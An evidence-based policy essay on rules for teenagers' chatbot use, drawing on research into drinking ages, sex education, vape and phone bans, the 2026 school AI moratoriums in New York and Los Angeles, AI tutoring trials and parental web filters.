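The usual contrast is with DARE (Drug Abuse Resistance Education), in which American police officers visited classrooms to teach children to refuse drugs. West and O'Neal (2004), in *Project D.A.R.E. Outcome Effectiveness Revisited*, combined 11 evaluations of the original programme and found a near-zero effect that was not statistically significant. Lynam, Milich and colleagues (1999), in *Project DARE*, followed up 1,002 people ten years after they had received either DARE or their school's standard drug education, and found no difference in drug use between the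 two groups.

The evidence doesn't quite show that teaching children to abstain fails and teaching them to be careful works. SHAHRP's comparison schools weren't teaching abstinence, and some used harm-minimisation materials. DARE also differed from SHAHRP in who taught it and how, so its failure can't be attributed to its goal alone. Some abstinence programmes did better than DARE. McBride and colleagues cite one that reduced alcohol-related harm by 11% among pupils who drank without supervision, and another, Project Northlands, that reduced drinking after three years of work in and beyond the classroom.

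However, Project Northlands had no significant effect on the pupils at greatest risk, those who were already drinking when it began. An abstinence message is of little use to people who have already started drinking.

### Sex education and clean needles

Sex education offers a more direct test, because researchers have randomly assigned teenagers to abstinence programmes. In the largest such study, the research company Mathematica evaluated four programmes for the American government. *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs* (Trenholm, Devaney and colleagues, 2007) followed 2,057 young people for four to six years. By the end, about half of the programme group and half of the control group had never had sex. Among those who had, the average age at first sex was 14.9 in both groups.

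The researchers found no effect from the programmes, a result that supported neither side. Unprotected sex was equally common in the two groups, so abstinence teaching had not put teenagers off condoms, contrary to critics' warnings.

A different sort of abstinence programme did delay sex. In *Efficacy of a Theory-Based Abstinence-Only Intervention Over 24 Months*, Jemmott, Jemmott and Fong (2010) tested one with 662 African American pupils in their early teens. Two years later, about a third of those who took it had started having sex, compared with nearly half of a control group. But the programme asked pupils to wait until they were ready, whereas the government-funded ones asked them to wait until marriage, and it did not disparage condoms. Supporters of comprehensive sex education also teach pupils to delay sex.

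Comprehensive sex education programmes encourage teenagers to delay sex and also explain contraception. Chin, Sipe and colleagues (2012) reviewed 66 studies of these programmes and found that they reduced sexual activity and unprotected sex. The 23 studies of abstinence education they reviewed were too inconsistent to support a conclusion. *More Comprehensive Sex Education Reduced Teen Births* (Mark and Wu, 2022) compared American counties before and after they received federal money for comprehensive programmes, and found that teenage birth rates fell by more than 3%. Giving teenagers practical information did not lead more of them to have sex, the fear that most often stops schools from providing it.

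Harm reduction began with clean-needle programmes. Aspinall, Nambiar and colleagues (2014) pooled studies of these programmes and found about a third less HIV transmission where people used them, though the margin of error just included no effect. Clean needles and condoms each block a particular route to harm while the activity itself continues. Alcohol has no equivalent, because the alcohol itself makes a drinker crash the car.

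### When adults supervise the drinking

Some parents give a 15-year-old a glass of wine at dinner, hoping she will learn moderation and won't need to drink in a park. This is the closest precedent for supervised chatbot use, and it has turned out badly.

Mattick, Clare and colleagues (2018) followed 1,927 Australian teenagers for six years, from about the age of 13, and asked each year where they got alcohol. Compared with teenagers whom nobody supplied, those who got alcohol only from their parents had about two and a half times the odds of later binge drinking and of alcohol-related harm. They were also about twice as likely to get alcohol from other people the following year, which their parents might have hoped to prevent by supplying it. Teenagers who got alcohol from other people were at even greater risk of binge drinking and harm.

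*Influence of Family Factors and Supervised Alcohol Use on Adolescent Alcohol Use and Harms* (McMorris, Catalano and colleagues, 2011) found that pupils who had drunk under adult supervision went on to report more harm from alcohol. The study followed 1,945 pupils from about age 13 in the American state of Washington, where schools and parents mostly taught abstinence, and the Australian state of Victoria, where many favoured harm minimisation. By the second year, 67% of the Victorian pupils and 35% of those in Washington had drunk with an adult present. A year later, 36% of the Victorians and 21% of the Americans reported harms such as fights and blackouts. Families that serve alcohol to children differ from families that don't, and no statistical adjustment removes every such difference. A parent might also supply alcohol because a child has already started asking for it. Still, supervised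 drinking was linked to more harm in both states, despite their different attitudes.

The two states differ in many ways besides their approach to teenage drinking, so the gap between them proves little. The pattern within each state is more informative, and it doesn't support the idea that early drinking practice with an adult makes teenagers safer drinkers. Bars don't seem to provide useful supervision either. Wagenaar and Toomey report that most outlets regularly sell to minors or to people who are already drunk. They also report that when the legal age is lower, young people buy most of their alcohol in shops and drink it in homes, cars and parks.

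These findings are in tension with SHAHRP, which counted an increase in pupils who were either non-drinkers or supervised drinkers as a success. The studies can be reconciled, since drinking with a parent may be safer than drinking without one but riskier than not drinking. A parent therefore needs to know whether their child would otherwise drink unsupervised or not drink at all.

### Bans with a substitute next door

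When American states had different drinking ages, some teenagers drove to a neighboring state with a lower age to drink, then drove back. Miron and Tetelbaum cite research by Lovenheim and Slemrod showing that having a nearby place with a lower drinking age increased traffic deaths. This displacement added to the danger the law was meant to reduce. The national drinking age of 21 removed the reason for these trips.

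Teenagers might also have switched to other drugs. Wagenaar and Toomey report no sign of a compensating rise in drug use when the drinking age went up. Crost and Guerrero (2012), in *The Effect of Alcohol Availability on Marijuana Use*, used the birthday method and found that marijuana use fell sharply at 21, just as drinking rose. This suggests some people under 21 were using marijuana in place of alcohol. Whether that made them safer depends on which drug is more harmful and on whether they drove after using it.

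The danger is clearer with vaping, because the obvious substitute for a vape is a cigarette. In 2018 San Francisco banned sales of flavoured tobacco products, including flavoured vapes and menthol cigarettes. *A Difference-in-Differences Analysis of Youth Smoking and a Ban on Sales of Flavored Tobacco Products in San Francisco* (Friedman, 2021) compared the change in smoking among the city's high-school students with the change in other school districts. After the ban, the odds that a San Francisco student had smoked recently were more than twice what would have been expected from the trend elsewhere.

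San Francisco's flavour ban took effect in July 2018, but the city did not begin to enforce it until January 2019. Liu, Hartman and colleagues (2022) later pointed out that the city's students had answered the survey in late 2018, before enforcement began. Some shops may have stopped selling flavoured products early. Even so, a survey taken before enforcement is weak evidence about the effects of enforcement, and the study doesn't support opponents of flavour bans as strongly as they have claimed.

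A later study with better timing also found displacement, though in an older age group. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) examined state restrictions using survey answers from more than 240,000 Americans aged 18 to 29. Relative to the trend elsewhere, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rose by 2.2 points, or roughly three more daily smokers for every five fewer daily vapers. If smoking is several times as harmful as vaping, as most researchers believe, restrictions with that effect would do more harm than good in this age group. Teenagers who have never smoked may respond differently.

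### Where the comparison with AI assistants fails

Four conditions seem to account for much of the difference between these results, though anyone drawing general rules from so few cases should be cautious:

| | Alcohol | Flavoured vapes | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a seller to police? | Yes, and checks halve illegal sales | Yes | No |
| Is there a close substitute? | Alcohol from another state or an older friend; perhaps marijuana | Cigarettes, which are more harmful | No |
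| Can use be made fairly safe? | Only by drinking less | Only in part | Largely, with contraception |
| Does a teenager lose much by abstaining? | Little | Little, unless she already smokes | It depends on her age and relationship |

Prohibition worked best for alcohol, where authorities could police sellers and drinking had little benefit for a 16-year-old. Harm reduction worked best where there was no seller to police and a specific precaution was effective. AI assistants don't fit either pattern neatly.

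Chatbot sellers are easier to police than alcohol sellers in some ways. There are thousands of liquor shops, but only a handful of companies run the chatbots that most teenagers use, and a company can change its rules for everybody in a day. In other ways, access to chatbots is harder to control. A shop can refuse a customer at every purchase, whereas a chatbot account can stay open for years after a single check. An older friend also gives up less by lending a phone for a few minutes than by sharing a bottle. And some AI models are free for anyone to download and run, which leaves no seller to inspect.

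Young people can get around a chatbot ban more easily than they could get around a drinking age. Congress could stop them from driving across state borders to drink by making the drinking age the same everywhere, but a national age limit for chatbots wouldn't stop them from using a service run from another country. Nobody knows whether the typical substitute is worse than the chatbot it replaces, as cigarettes are worse than vapes, or equivalent, like the same beer from a different shop.

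The analogy with alcohol misleads most on the third condition. Every extra drink adds some risk, so a rule that reduces total drinking will usually reduce harm. With chatbots, the kind of conversation probably matters more than the number. The 14-year-old could ask for help with algebra every night without getting any closer to a dangerous reply about self-harm, while another child could get one in a first conversation. That makes chatbots more like sex or injected drugs, where a specific precaution can block a specific harm. Companies can build such precautions into the product, which brewers can't do without removing the alcohol. But chatbot safeguards lack the decades of evidence that support condoms, and they can change with the next update.

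For the same reason, the findings on parents who supply alcohol don't show that supervised use of an AI assistant would fail. A parent who sits with a child while she checks a chatbot's answer against her textbook is teaching her a skill she will need, whereas pouring her a glass of wine mostly just gives her alcohol. Still, Mattick and colleagues found that permission for limited use came before wider use that the parents had not arranged, which ought to worry parents who permit a chatbot for homework only. A teenager who gets used to ChatGPT by doing algebra with it may later talk to it about her personal problems, which she might not have done if it had never been on the family laptop. Researchers could test this by following families with different rules, as Mattick and colleagues did.

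The benefits of AI assistants also weaken the comparison. A drinking age deprives a 17-year-old of some enjoyment, which Carpenter and Dobkin estimate is worth less than the danger. A ban on AI assistants would take away her help with schoolwork and personal questions, and a legislature can't treat that loss as zero just because it is hard to measure. Companion chatbots are more like alcohol in this respect, at least if their main attraction is the attachment that also makes them risky.

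Wagenaar and Toomey report that alcohol-related crashes among 18- to 20-year-olds began to fall the month after the drinking-age law changed. Researchers could detect the effect that quickly because the authorities recorded the date of each crash and the driver's age. Nobody keeps such a record of the harm that follows conversations with chatbots, so a state that copied the drinking age exactly would have no way of telling whether it had repeated that success or San Francisco's possible failure.

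## Setting a rule at school

Schools already record marks, absences and punishments, so they can usually learn more about an AI rule's effects than a state can. Their leaders have three main options: block chatbots, leave their use open, or permit a chosen tool for chosen tasks. Schools can prevent lost learning more easily than other harms, because they decide what pupils practise and how to test them. They have much less control over whether a 14-year-old asks ChatGPT about a friend in the evening.

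### What a block can reach

Schools block chatbots with filtering software on school devices and networks. The Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, uses a filter that stops students from opening any website or app it classes as an AI tool. The filter also works on a student's own computer while she is signed in to her district account, according to Dale in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. When she is signed out, the district cannot stop her from using a chatbot for schoolwork on her own device, and it has no policy against it.

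Blocking AI assistants on the school's network leaves a large gap, since most teenagers who use AI do so on a personal device. A phone with a mobile connection doesn't need the school's network, and students do most homework out of its range.

AI is also hard to block when it is built into other software. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) explains that Google Search summarises its results with generative AI by default, and that Canva and PowerPoint use it for pictures and layouts. Some translation and read-aloud tools also use generative AI. Los Angeles has told students not to interact with Google's summaries, but students have probably read a summary before they decide whether to interact with it. Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, told Klein that districts announcing a ban probably mean they are turning off chatbots and tools that write students' essays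 or solve maths problems for them.

New York City, the largest district, is trying to go further. In September 2026 it said it would switch off the AI features in 38 programs, which it did not name. Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels acknowledged that more programs may have such features, because companies add AI when they update their products (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*). If the city can't separate the AI from a program, it will drop the whole program. A school that blocks AI may therefore lose software that its teachers chose for other reasons.

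Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group critical of classroom AI, calls it "a lazy argument" to say that schools shouldn't try because AI is everywhere. She expects bans to push companies into removing their products' worst features. That is plausible when the ban comes from a district with about 900,000 students, which can refuse to buy, but a single school has little leverage.

A block protects some work even if students can get around it. If the 14-year-old writes an essay in class on a filtered laptop, with her phone put away, her teacher can be fairly sure that she wrote it, but the block gives no such assurance for an essay she writes at home.

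### New York's first block

According to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, New York previously blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, weeks after Los Angeles did, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed. New York had reversed its decision by May.

New York City schools' first block on ChatGPT was less strict than its reputation. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, Banks, then the schools chancellor, explained that the city put ChatGPT on the same restricted list as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, and that any school could request access for its staff and students. He thought the initial caution was justified but came to believe that fear had obscured the technology's uses, and that students would need to understand it in their working lives. He gave no figures on cheating, marks or use of ChatGPT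 during the block, so the city's reversal is weak evidence that blocking fails.

In March 2026 the city proposed a policy closer to the third option. *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model* (Gould, 2026) describes a draft that gave a red light to using AI for assigning grades, a green light to translation and a yellow light to research. Almost all student use fell under yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. Parents objected strongly, and Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". Policymakers who sort tasks by risk still have to set rules for the middle category, where most homework falls.

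### What large school systems do in 2026

The city's replacement is much stricter. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI from preschool through eighth grade, which covers nearly 600,000 children. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. High schools may apply to host one of five pilots, and participation is capped at 50,000 students citywide and five classes per school. In the pilots, students may use Edia, a maths tool, for up to 20 minutes a week and Quill, a reading and writing tool, for up to 15. Students with disabilities and those learning English can keep the tools they need.

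Los Angeles went further on the same day and removed generative AI from district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Before that, students aged 13 or older could use approved tools once they completed lessons in digital citizenship and reviewed the district's rules, according to K-12 Dive. *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Norwegian government decided to bar children aged 6 to 13 from using generative AI in school from late August, and to let those aged 14 to 16 use it only under a teacher's supervision.

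England has focused on the AI products themselves. The UK government's *Generative AI*, a set of safety standards updated in January 2026, describes how AI tools for pupils should behave. Tes reported that a minister said in November that AI chatbots should not be used in schools at all (*AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). These positions are hard to reconcile unless he meant general-purpose chatbots, because the standards cover personal tutors and chatbots built for learning.

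| School system | Main rule | What it means for the 14-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Moratorium through eighth grade; limited pilots in high school | No AI in eighth grade; in ninth, perhaps 20 minutes of maths coaching a week if her class is in a pilot |
| Los Angeles | No generative AI on district devices this school year | No AI on her school laptop |
| Norway | Barred at 6–13; supervised at 14–16 | She may use it with a teacher supervising |
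| England | Standards for products used in schools | It depends on her school and what it buys |

Most American districts still allow some AI use, according to Mills Rodrigo, but pressure for bans is growing. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium. In China, by contrast, the education ministry issued a framework in November 2026 for teaching AI literacy to primary and secondary students, with 12 indicators covering values, knowledge, skills and thinking, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026).

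The usual objection to the American bans is that they will widen inequality. In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026), Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, says that children from middle- and upper-income families will learn to use AI anyway and that poor children will suffer. But in the Pew survey, the poorest teenagers were the most likely to do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot, so they don't seem to lack access. A school could give them a teacher who notices when they let the chatbot think for them, and a block takes that away.

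Some students in New York object that the rule is too weak. *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026) reports that they have found AI in teachers' slideshows, quizzes and posters, which the policy allows, and that some want the same ban for staff. The risk to learning is different, because a teacher who generates a quiz isn't skipping practice she needs. But students may take a rule less seriously if the adults who enforce it seem exempt.

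New York has promised recommendations by April 2027. It may struggle to tell what its moratorium has changed, because officials admit they have little hard data on how much AI schools used beforehand. They have also declined to release the results of a school survey on the subject, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

### What phone bans did

The AI bans of 2026 are too new to have results, so the nearest evidence comes from school phone bans. Like an AI block, a phone ban applies during the school day but not in the evening. A phone ban is easier to enforce, because a teacher can see a phone but can't see which paragraphs came from a chatbot.

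*School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) reports on the SMART Schools study, which compared 20 English secondary schools that forbade recreational phone use with 10 that allowed it. The researchers surveyed 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 and collected usage figures from their phones. Pupils in the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school time, including about half an hour less on social media. But the researchers found no clear difference in total use on weekdays or at weekends. Either pupils made up the time at home, or 40 minutes was too small a difference to detect in their total use.

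Wellbeing was also about the same. The estimated difference was about half a point on a scale from 14 to 70, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a difference of three points, which the researchers had set as the smallest that would matter. They found no difference in sleep, attainment or disruptive behaviour either. The study compared schools during one period, so it could have missed a benefit if schools had adopted bans because their pupils were struggling. And 16 of the 20 restrictive schools let pupils keep their phones in their bags, so the study tested fairly weak bans.

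The American study *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) examined a stronger rule, under which schools made students lock their phones in pouches. The data covered about 4,600 schools, according to The 74's *Five Things to Know About Largest Cell Phone Ban Study* (2026), which calls it the largest study of its kind. The share of students using phones in class for non-academic purposes fell from 61% to 13%, according to a summary by Whiteboard Advisors, an education consultancy.

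The effect on attention is less certain. Teachers reported fewer distractions, but Allcott and colleagues found little change in how well students said they paid attention. Average test scores hardly changed. They rose modestly in high schools, mainly in maths, and fell slightly in middle schools.

In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, Figlio and Özek (2025) followed individual students in a large urban Florida district after a state ban took effect. Test scores rose significantly in the second year, by roughly three percentiles on that year's last test, judging from a chart in NBER's *School Cell Phone Bans and Student Achievement*. Unexcused absences also fell, which Figlio and Özek say may explain much of the gain.

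| Outcome | England, restrictive schools | Florida district | US schools with locked pouches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades or test scores | No difference | Higher in the second year | Close to no change on average |
| Wellbeing | No difference | Not studied | Lower in the first year, higher later |
| Behaviour and discipline | No difference in disruption | More suspensions at first, then back to normal | More incidents at first, then fading |

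The difference in attendance may partly explain why scores rose in Florida but not nationally, since the pouch study found little effect on attendance. If so, Florida's results are a poor guide to the effects of blocking AI. Nobody has suggested that students skip school because of ChatGPT, so blocking it is unlikely to improve attendance.

Two findings seem likely to carry over. The first is that a school rule can sharply cut use during lessons without clearly changing a teenager's total use, so blocking chatbots on school laptops may do little to reduce emotional dependence. The second is that first-year results can mislead. City Journal's *Do School Phone Bans Work?* reports that wellbeing in the pouch study fell at first but was 0.16 standard deviations higher in the second year, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 56th. A committee reporting after seven months,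 as New York's will, might have recommended abandoning the pouches.

### What happens when students learn with AI

The phone studies can't show what a student loses or gains by working with a chatbot. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known evidence on this, a randomised experiment that tested versions of all three options on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023.

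In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised problems, and they then took an unaided exam on the same material. During practice, one group had an open chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another had a tutor that gave hints and was meant to withhold the answer. The rest had only their notes and textbooks. Both AI tools ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

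| Group | Marks in practice, compared with no AI | Marks in the unaided exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that withholds answers | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The exam showed that students with the open chatbot had learned less than those with no AI, although the practice marks alone had made both tools look very effective. Many of these students' messages were just requests for the answer. They thought they had done about as well as the others, which is a reason for caution about surveys in which teenagers say that AI helps them learn.

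The tutor avoided the harm, but students who used it didn't learn measurably more than those who used a textbook. It is also unclear which of its features mattered. Besides telling it to hold back answers, the researchers gave it the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, whereas the open chatbot got only about half the problems right. Some of the harm from the open chatbot may have come from its wrong answers rather than from students' reliance on it.

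Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so an open chatbot would now mislead students less often but give them more reason to copy its answers. Only repeating the experiment with a current model would show which effect is larger. The exam also came straight after practice, so the result is weak evidence of what students would remember a month later.

A trial in Nigeria had a much more positive result. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) randomly offered first-year senior secondary students a place in an after-school English programme. For six weeks in 2024, the students worked with Microsoft Copilot, which also ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. Their English scores ended up 0.23 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's, enough to lift a typical student from the 50th percentile to about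 the 59th. On the full test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations.

The comparison group had no after-school programme, so the gain includes whatever the extra hours with a teacher would have produced without Copilot. In Turkey, every group practised for the same length of time. The two trials are compatible if AI helps when it adds instruction that students would not otherwise get, and harms when it replaces work they would have done themselves. The 14-year-old could experience both effects in one evening if she asked ChatGPT to explain a step her teacher rushed through and then to finish the exercise.

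Later trials have put an adult between the student and the model. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues studied 900 tutors and 1,800 American students. They gave some of the tutors a GPT-4 tool that suggested what to say next, and those tutors' students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. In *AI Tutoring Can Safely and Effectively Support Students* (2025), Google and the British maths platform Eedi tested the LearnLM model with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked each message before it was sent and approved about three-quarters of them with little or no editing. Pupils who had this help solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, while those who had only human tutors solved 61%.

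That last trial was small, and the companies that ran it sell or build such tools. Its result also depends on a tutor reading everything, which few schools can afford. Still, both trials suggest that strictly supervised AI can improve on ordinary tutoring, though neither supports leaving a student alone with a general-purpose chatbot.

These experiments count against open use for practice and homework, at least in subjects where students learn by working through problems. They also give some support to blocking AI, since the Turkish students without it did better in the exam than those with the open chatbot, and no worse than those with the tutor. A chosen tool is worthwhile mainly where it provides teaching the school can't otherwise supply. New York's pilots may be too small to show whether their tools do this. Using a tool for 15 or 20 minutes a week, compared with the Nigerian students'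 three hours or so, might not change exam results much in either direction.

### One rule, by age and task

Suppose that a secondary school for ages 11 to 18 chooses the third option. It could borrow its limits from New York and its product requirements from England, and write a rule like this:

| Task | Ages 11–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths practice | No AI | Approved tutor that gives hints, in class, 20 minutes a week | The same tutor, in class or at home |
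| Research | The teacher shows an AI answer and the class checks it | Approved assistant, with a teacher present | Approved assistant; pupils check its claims against other sources |
| Essays | No AI | Pupils draft alone; the tool may then comment, in class | The same, in class or at home, with a note of what the tool did |
| Work that counts towards a final mark | No AI | No AI | No AI, unless the course is about using it |
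| Personal problems | A member of staff | A member of staff | A member of staff |

At every age, pupils with disabilities and those still learning the language of instruction would keep the tools they need to follow lessons. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* sets out the same exception for New York. The law requires that exception for technology in a disabled student's formal education plan.

The line at 13 follows the minimum age in OpenAI's rules. A stricter rule below that age has some support, because the Turkish and Nigerian trials took place in high schools and can't show that a hint-giving tutor is harmless for an 11-year-old. But the trials also don't show that the benefits begin at 13, and Norway's choice of 14 is about as defensible.

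The school needs to define "approved" specifically, and it can use the English standards to test its maths tutor. Under those standards, the tutor should start with a hint or a partial step, ask the pupil to attempt the problem, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also report how often pupils try to get it to do the work for them. It should not flatter pupils, make "I think" statements or be designed to keep them talking, and it should have time limits that they can't bypass. The tutor may not meet these requirements in practice, so a teacher should spend an hour trying to get the answers out of it before any pupil uses it.

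To protect privacy, the school would sign a contract with the company before anyone logs in. The contract would allow the company to collect only what the tool needs and forbid it to train models on pupils' work. Pupils would use school accounts so that they don't have to give the company a personal email address, and the school would tell them in plain words what the tool records and who can read it. New York State already requires every vendor to sign an agreement about student data. But Samuels acknowledges that the city's review covers only privacy and security for now, not whether a tool teaches anything. A school should therefore also ask the company how students who used the tool did on a test without it.

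Each unit would end with a supervised test without AI, on paper or on a filtered laptop, and homework would count for little or nothing towards the final mark. The 14-year-old could still cheat on her algebra homework, but she would gain little or nothing by it and would quickly find out what she hadn't learned. Her teacher wouldn't have to prove that she had cheated, which matters because New York's teachers told Gould that AI use on homework is widespread but hard to prove. The tests would take up lesson time, and some pupils who write slowly would need longer to finish. For coursework too long to do in class, a teacher can ask the pupil to explain parts of it aloud.

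Some lessons would cover AI itself. New York now requires two 45-minute modules in high school on how AI works, its biases, data privacy and its proper uses. In 2023 Banks described a more active lesson, in which students at a middle school in Queens put questions to ChatGPT and then researched whether the answers were accurate. Pupils need to be able to check answers this way at home, where the school's filter doesn't apply. None of the learning trials tested whether such lessons reduce harm, and school programmes on alcohol had very mixed results, so 90 minutes a year is a weak reason to drop other protections.

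The last row of the table will sometimes fail. Suppose that the 14-year-old, in the middle of an algebra exercise, types into the maths tutor that she doesn't want to be alive. The rule should already have settled what happens next:

1. The tool stops the exercise, urges her to talk to a person, shows her how to reach a crisis service and alerts the member of staff responsible for child protection.
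2. Her teacher speaks to her privately and listens. The teacher doesn't promise to keep it secret, and makes sure that she isn't left alone if she may be in immediate danger.
3. The teacher tells the child-protection lead at once, in person. The lead decides whom to call, which will usually include her parents unless they may be part of the problem.
4. A qualified counsellor takes over the support. New York's policy likewise reserves counselling and crisis intervention for qualified staff.
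5. Nobody punishes her for using the maths tool to talk about something else.

The same steps should apply if she tells her teacher about a conversation with ChatGPT on her own phone, even if the phone was against the rules. Otherwise the school gives her a reason to keep quiet.

The first step depends on software that may make mistakes. Under the English standards, a tool should detect mentions of suicide and self-harm, references to anxiety or depression, negative emotional language and spikes in use at night. A pupil writing about *Hamlet* could trigger several of these alerts. If most alerts are false, staff will start to skim them. And if pupils learn that the AI maths tutor reports their feelings, some will confide instead in a chatbot that alerts nobody, which is the most worrying kind of displacement. The standards reduce that risk a little, since routine reports to teachers should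 describe how much a pupil confides without showing what she wrote. The school can also make sure that pupils know a counsellor's name before they need help.

### Signs that the rule is failing

Blocked requests on the school network may fall only because pupils have moved to their phones, so a school would learn more by watching for these signs:

- **Homework improves and unaided tests don't.** This is the pattern from the Turkish experiment, and the school can check for it every term with marks it already has.
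- **An anonymous survey finds as much use as before, or more, outside the approved tools.** The school needs to run the survey once before the rule starts, or it will have the same problem as New York.
- **Teachers apply the rule differently.** If one English teacher allows AI comments on a draft and another treats them as plagiarism, pupils will learn which teacher to fear, and little about AI.
- **Approved software changes without warning.** An update can add a chatbot to a program that had none when the school reviewed it.
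- **Pupils who need assistive tools stop using them.** They may be afraid of looking like cheats, or a teacher may have misunderstood the exception.
- **Staff hear about bad conversations with chatbots only after an emergency.** Pupils may believe that asking for help will get them into trouble.
- **Punishments fall more heavily on some groups than on others.**

Florida's school phone ban is a warning about punishing students who break a rule. Figlio and Özek found that suspensions rose significantly when enforcement began, especially among Black students. In schools where phone use had been high, in-school suspensions of Black students rose by 30%, while the rates for white and Hispanic students held steady, according to Pineapple Report's *Florida Study*. The rates returned to normal a year later, but students suspended in the first year had already missed lessons. The Hechinger Report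 notes that the records don't show whether schools gave warnings first, so it isn't clear whether Black students broke the rule more often or were punished more harshly for the same behavior.

An AI rule is easier to enforce unfairly than a phone ban. A teacher who confiscates a phone has seen it, but a teacher who accuses a pupil of using a chatbot often only suspects that the essay is too good for that pupil to have written. Software for detecting AI text can make this worse. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors and found that, on average, they wrongly flagged as AI-written more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. Detectors have changed since then, but a school should want proof that they have improved before it relies on one.

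New York City's penalties for AI use range from a meeting with parents to suspension, the same as for plagiarism, and some teachers say the city hasn't made clear which to apply. A school can narrow that range in advance. For a first offence, the pupil could redo the work under supervision, which makes up for the practice she skipped if she is guilty and takes an hour of her time if she isn't. The school would also log every accusation, including those a teacher settles informally, and compare them each term by race, disability and first language, because it would notice unequal treatment too late if it looked only at suspensions.

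## Setting a rule at home

Parents judge their AI rules by what they happen to notice, whereas a school can check its rule against test results every term. Parents can forbid chatbots, filter them, monitor what their child writes, set conditions on use, or use them with the child. Researchers call these approaches parental mediation, and most of their evidence about it comes from television, web browsing and social media.

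### What filters did for web pages

Filtering takes the least effort from parents, who only have to switch it on once. Przybylski and Nash (2017), in *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents*, tested whether it works, using interviews with 515 British adolescents aged 12 to 15 and a parent or carer of each. Of the adults, 115 had a filter on their home connection, 277 didn't, and 123 didn't know. The adolescents were asked about seven bad experiences online, such as seeing sexual material that made them uncomfortable. According to the news site Zawya (2017), 17% of those with filters and 22% of those without reported one, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. With so few families, the study could have missed a modest benefit. One of the seven experiences was someone else using the child's password, which a web filter can't prevent.

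In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, Przybylski and Nash (2018) then looked only at sexual images, a better test of whether filters serve their purpose. They analysed a 2010 survey of 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16, mostly from the European Union, and ran a new survey of 1,004 British pairs with children aged 14 or 15.

| Adolescents who had recently seen | Europe, no filter | Europe, filter | Households that must filter to spare one adolescent | Britain, no filter | Britain, filter |
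|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sexual images | 23% | 16% | 15 | 39% | 39% |
| Nudity | 17% | 12% | 17 | 36% | 32% |
| People having sex | 13% | 9% | 24 | 20% | 23% |
| Violent sex | 4% | 2% | 77 | 7% | 14% |

The number of households that would need a filter to keep one young person from seeing sexual images is one divided by the difference in risk. Przybylski and Nash wanted it to be below 10, a strict standard for something that is often free. The estimate of 15 is probably too low, because parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use a filter as parents of 16-year-olds, and 11-year-olds see far fewer sexual images anyway. If the age groups were of similar size, age alone would account for about 3 of the 7 percentage points, and the number of households would be closer to 28.

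In Britain, filters showed no overall effect, and adolescents in filtered homes were twice as likely to have seen violent pornography. Filters are very unlikely to have caused that. Some parents probably installed them after discovering what their child had watched. This could also hide a benefit of filters in the other British figures.

Filters also block pages that teenagers have good reason to read. Przybylski and Nash worry that filters block information on health and relationships, especially for gay and transgender teenagers who can't easily get it offline. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank, shares the concern about overblocking. It adds that filters often miss obscene material, children can often disable them, and some of a child's devices won't have one.

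Web filters are poorly suited to chatbots. A filter usually checks an address against a list, which works because a web page is much the same for every visitor. ChatGPT writes a new reply each time at the same address, and encryption hides the text from the home router. The filter therefore has to block all of ChatGPT or none of it, and can't allow help with algebra while stopping a later conversation about self-harm. OpenAI can block individual replies inside the product, although whether a reply is dangerous may depend on what the child wrote an hour earlier.

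### Restriction and discussion

*Reducing Harm From Media* (Chen and Shi, 2019) pooled 52 studies of parental mediation with 74,159 participants. Restriction was better than discussion at reducing the time children spent on media, but discussion and shared use were better at reducing risks such as cyberbullying and exposure to sexual content. With chatbots, the kind of conversation probably matters more than the hours, so discussion seems the better approach. However, the results varied with the child's age, the medium, the risk and the culture. *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries* (2026) reports that a later review of 88 studies concluded that no single approach suits everyone.

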